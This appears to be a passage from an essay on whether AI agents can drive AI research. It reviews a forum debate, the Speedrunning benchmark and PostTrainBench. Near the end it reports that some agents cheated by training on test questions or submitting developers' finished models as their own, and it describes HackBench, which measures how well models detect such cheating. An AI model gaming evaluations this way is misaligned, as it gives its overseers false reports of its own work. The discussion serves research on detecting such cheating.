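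In linear algebra, for example, a model that has read the definition of an eigenvector might write the exercise "find a list of numbers that this matrix multiplies by 3". For the matrix that doubles the first number in a list and triples the second, one answer is (0, 1), since the matrix turns it into (0, 3). A program can check the answer with a single multiplication. The model can write the exercise before it can reliably solve such problems, and practice changes its weights, so Byrnes's argument about frozen models doesn't apply.

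Nesov thinks choosing what to practise next is a general skill that carries over as a model's understanding grows. Another forum commenter doubts this, but accepts that some parts of the work are similar everywhere, such as noticing that training has become unstable. Designers also have to notice when a model is exploiting a quirk of the environment that won't help in the real world, and the commenter argues that this takes knowledge of the field. A model training itself to manage hospitals would need to know a good deal about hospitals to see that its practice was unrealistic.

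The same commenter expects developers to improve AI mainly by training particular skills. Developers could make a model good at any skill they chose, but they couldn't cover every skill. If each skill cost $1 million in computing power, a developer with $1 billion a year could add 1,000 skills a year, which might still leave out most of what the world's experts do. Once one model had a skill, using that skill would become much cheaper, because other models could hand the work to that model instead of learning the skill themselves.

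The result might be a large group of specialised models rather than one broadly superhuman model. The group could meet the definition of broadly superhuman if it worked as a single system and had a way to divide up problems that cross several fields.

Nesov agrees that models must know enough to choose and state a problem, but argues that this takes less knowledge than solving it. His argument works well for eigenvectors, because the textbook supplies the concept and a program can check the answers. It is less convincing for concepts that nobody has thought of yet, because no textbook contains them and a program can't check whether a new definition is worth having.

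Byrnes goes further and predicts that a closed system of language models won't be able to invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. One reader disagreed, citing a new AI system whose progress resembled that of human mathematicians, but admitted that the system probably hadn't invented useful concepts. Byrnes answered that the system relied on the proof checker Lean to identify valid proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed. That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't show that a system with a proof checker must stop improving.

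### Following a recipe in practice

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment quite close to the memorised-recipe case. It used a public competition in which people train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on a machine with eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3.

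Each of the 19 tasks gave an AI agent the code behind one record and asked it to match the next one. The researchers measured the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it would score 0.5.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. The hints were an outline of the required code, a plain-language description of the changes and a short paper about them. With all three, the best agent, built on OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 46%. Agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because they tried complicated changes and produced code that didn't work.

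These agents were given most of the recipe. If competitors published any of the records before the models' training data ended, some of the winning code may also have been in that data. Even so, the agents usually failed to reproduce the full improvement. Carrying out a recipe for AI training therefore took more skill than the thought experiment suggests, at least for models available in early 2025.

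One task needed FlexAttention, a software component released in August 2024, possibly too late for the models to have learned about it. Adding an explanation with examples to each model's input lowered o3-mini's score from 0.10 to 0.06 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.09 to 0.07. This fits Byrnes's view that models use concepts poorly when those concepts are missing from their weights, but the support is weak because all four scores were very low.

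A successor would also have to build on earlier improvements. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had the best agent continue from its own code instead of from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When the agent started the second improvement from the human record, it recovered about 60%, so flaws in its earlier work seem to have caused much of the decline.

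### Training a model without a recipe

The later *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent received a base model, a test on which to raise the model's score, internet access and ten hours with one powerful chip. The agent had to find or write its own training data and choose its own method. The researchers used seven tests and four base models with between 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights.

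In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to improve a base model that had solved none of 20 sample Python problems. Claude collected about 203,000 training examples and filtered out any that resembled the test. The first training run was so slow that Claude's command timed out more than a third of the way through. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training and fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the test program. It then trained again on 30,000 examples. The final model solved 37.3% of the test problems. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and using Claude cost $4.62.

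This agent did more than recite, because when its plan failed, it worked out why and changed the plan, as the smaller-chips test requires. But it used a standard training method and public data, so the run shows competent engineering rather than invention.

The next table shows average scores across the four base models. The best agent overall used Claude Opus 4.6. The official models are the versions each developer trained for general use. The base models appear twice because they often fail at the chat format and do better with worked examples and no chat formatting.

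| Test | Base model, chat format | Base model, easier format | Best agent | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Python programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health conversations | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
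| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the models' average score from 7.5 to 23.2, but much of that gain may have come from teaching them to answer in the right format. Its lead over the untrained base models in the easier format comes entirely from one test, which measures how well a model calls software functions. On the other six tests, weighted as before, the agent's average is 18.9, slightly below the base models' 19.4.

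On a few narrow targets, agents beat the official models. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling functions, compared with 67% for Google's version. Another trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. A third agent's model scored 33% on graduate-level science, compared with 31%, but that difference could easily be chance. Official training can take thousands of hours of chip time, so beating it with ten hours is impressive. But each agent had only one test to improve on, while the developers were training their models for many purposes.

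Agents also improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 17.1 two months later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 23.2 by March 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores in the table probably understate what agents can do now.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that its developer had already trained and submitting it as their own. Submitting the official models would have scored 51.1 on average, more than twice the best agent's score without cheating. It is also a pure form of recitation, since the agent hands in a finished successor without training anything. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect cheating and gave the offending runs the base model's score.

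That protection is incomplete. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the PostTrainBench team later had to audit its published rankings again because agents had built training data around the test questions, copied from outside models, or submitted ready-made models. The paper also introduces HackBench, which measures how well language models can find cheating in complete records of AI research runs, and every model missed some of it. Developers use similar graders to train research agents, so if the graders miss cheating, the next generation of agents could learn to cheat too.

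### Whether the gains build on one another

The successor route can keep accelerating only if each new system makes the next improvement easier. Suppose the first AI researcher raises some measure of ability by 10 points, and each later generation adds 60% as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 6, 3.6 and so on, and their total never exceeds 25. If each generation instead adds 10% more than the last, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and they keep growing. Forethought's case for acceleration is based on estimates, not on measured gains across successive generations.

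The speedrun experiment is the closest thing to such a series, and its gains soon disappeared. It involved one agent from early 2025 and a very small model, so it provides little evidence about what today's agents would do. The rising PostTrainBench scores are more encouraging for the successor view. They show that AI is getting better at AI research, but people led the development of the agents tested, so the scores don't show that AI is causing the improvement.

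The companies' own measurements have the same limitation. OpenAI's agents completed a much larger share of its research tasks without help in October 2026 than in March. That could speed up research considerably, but completing a task doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Anthropic's index, as METR warned, covers work that is easy to verify.

Competitors in the speedrun invented Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's weights during training. They developed it for a model with 124 million weights, and other researchers later found that it also helped train much larger ones. The next thing to look for would be an agent that independently devises an improvement like Muon and finds that it still works at a much larger scale, which neither recitation nor ordinary engineering could explain.
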